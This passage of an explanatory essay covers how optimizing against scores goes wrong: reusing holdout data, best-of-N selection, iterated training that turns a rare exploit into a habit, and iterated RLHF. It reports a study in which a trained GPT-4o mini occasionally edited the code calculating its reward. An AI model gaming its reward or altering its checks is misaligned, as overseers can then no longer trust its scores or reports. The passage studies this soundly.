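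Direct feedback may still be better than a model's predictions of it. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, makes the same argument as Cursor and reports that training on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. However, watch time would also have risen if the recommender had learned to keep people watching videos they later regretted.

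### Asking the same customers again

A score can also mislead when the measurement has no flaw, because the operator uses the same results repeatedly. Suppose a company has renewal records for 10,000 past customers, half of whom renewed, and wants a program that predicts who will renew. If it tests a thousand programs that guess at random, the best should get about 51.6% right, only slightly above its true accuracy of 50%.

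Suppose the company then uses those results to design one more program. It reverses the predictions of every program that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all thousand. The new program will be right about roughly 60% of the same 10,000 customers, but only 50% of new ones. This one extra step, which used the earlier results, adds several times as much false accuracy as choosing the best of the thousand programs.

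The theory of *adaptive data analysis* describes this difference. If the operator fixes k questions in advance and measures each as a share of m customers, the chance that any answer is off by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2mε²).

With 100,000 customers and an allowed error of one percentage point, the operator can ask about 12 million questions and be 95% sure that every answer is within the limit. With 200,000 customers, the operator can ask about 6 × 10^15, because the number of questions allowed grows exponentially with the sample size.

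When each question can depend on earlier answers, the number of questions a sample can answer grows much more slowly with its size. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient method whose sample size has to grow with the square root of the number of questions, and reports that this is nearly the best any efficient method can do. Doubling the sample therefore allows only about four times as many questions. Reusing the data without any protection fails sooner, as the voting example shows. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) provides an algorithm for reusing a *holdout set*, the data set aside for checking results. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reports that this algorithm, too, can handle only a number of bad hypotheses proportional to the square of the holdout's size.

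For a company with slow outcomes, this favors breadth. It can score an enormous number of prediction programs on one set of two-year results, as long as it wrote them all before seeing those results. Each additional round on the same results makes the score less reliable, and new results take another two years. Ads avoid this problem when each round is shown to new users, but new users don't correct a bias like the one from the hidden cancel button.

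### From a selected output to a habit

Best-of-N can return an exploit without making the generator any more likely to write one. Suppose a generator writes a certain exploit once in a million outputs, and the exploit always gets the top score. A best-of-a-million search will probably return it, but the generator's next output still has a one-in-a-million chance of being the exploit.

Now suppose the operator instead asks for four outputs to each of many prompts, keeps the best one for each, and trains the generator to imitate the winners exactly. If the exploit made up a share p of the outputs before, it makes up 1 − (1 − p)^4 afterwards, which is nearly four times as much while p is small. After T rounds the share is

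1 − (1 − p)^(4^T).

Ten rounds raise the generator's chance of writing the exploit from one in a million to 65%, so it no longer needs further selection to produce it. Real training imitates less exactly and usually limits how far the model can change, so this chance would grow more slowly.

This route also needs breadth. With a million prompts, the first round produces four million outputs, about four of which are exploits. With ten thousand prompts, the first round has only a 4% chance of producing any. A company with millions of users is therefore more likely to generate rare exploits, which frequent training rounds then make common.

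Feedback in the prompt falls between these cases. The essay writer and the checklist editor changed their behavior only while the record of earlier attempts was in their prompts, so deleting the record would have restored the original behavior. McKee-Reid and colleagues then tested what happens when such behavior is trained into the weights. They trained GPT-4o mini on the highly rewarded outputs from its repeated attempts at a series of exploitable tasks, then gave it a new task without feedback. In two of three training runs, the model very occasionally edited the code that calculated its reward, which it never did after training on outputs from single attempts.

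Editing the reward code on an unfamiliar task is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a generator that acts as if it pursued the score itself. With best-of-N, the search as a whole acts that way, but the generator doesn't. A trained generator can carry the behavior into conversations where nobody is selecting outputs. But Composer's broken calls and the chatbot's goodbyes each exploited one particular flaw, and a model can have such a habit without representing the score. A model that pursued the score would look for a new flaw after the operator fixed the old one. The reward-code edits are weak evidence of such a general tendency, because they were very rare, every training task rewarded exploitation, and two of the three comparison runs stopped early after producing too few successes to continue.

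More rounds need not make exploitation worse if the operator makes the score more accurate between them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model for four rounds against a reward model, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Before each round, they collected new judgments of the latest outputs and retrained the smaller reward model. The gap between the two reward models' scores shrank from round to round, although most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some exploitation remained.

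When Wolf and colleagues began each round with the generator trained in the previous one, it often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, even with a better reward model. The most reliable method kept the judgments from every round but restarted the generator from its original weights each round.
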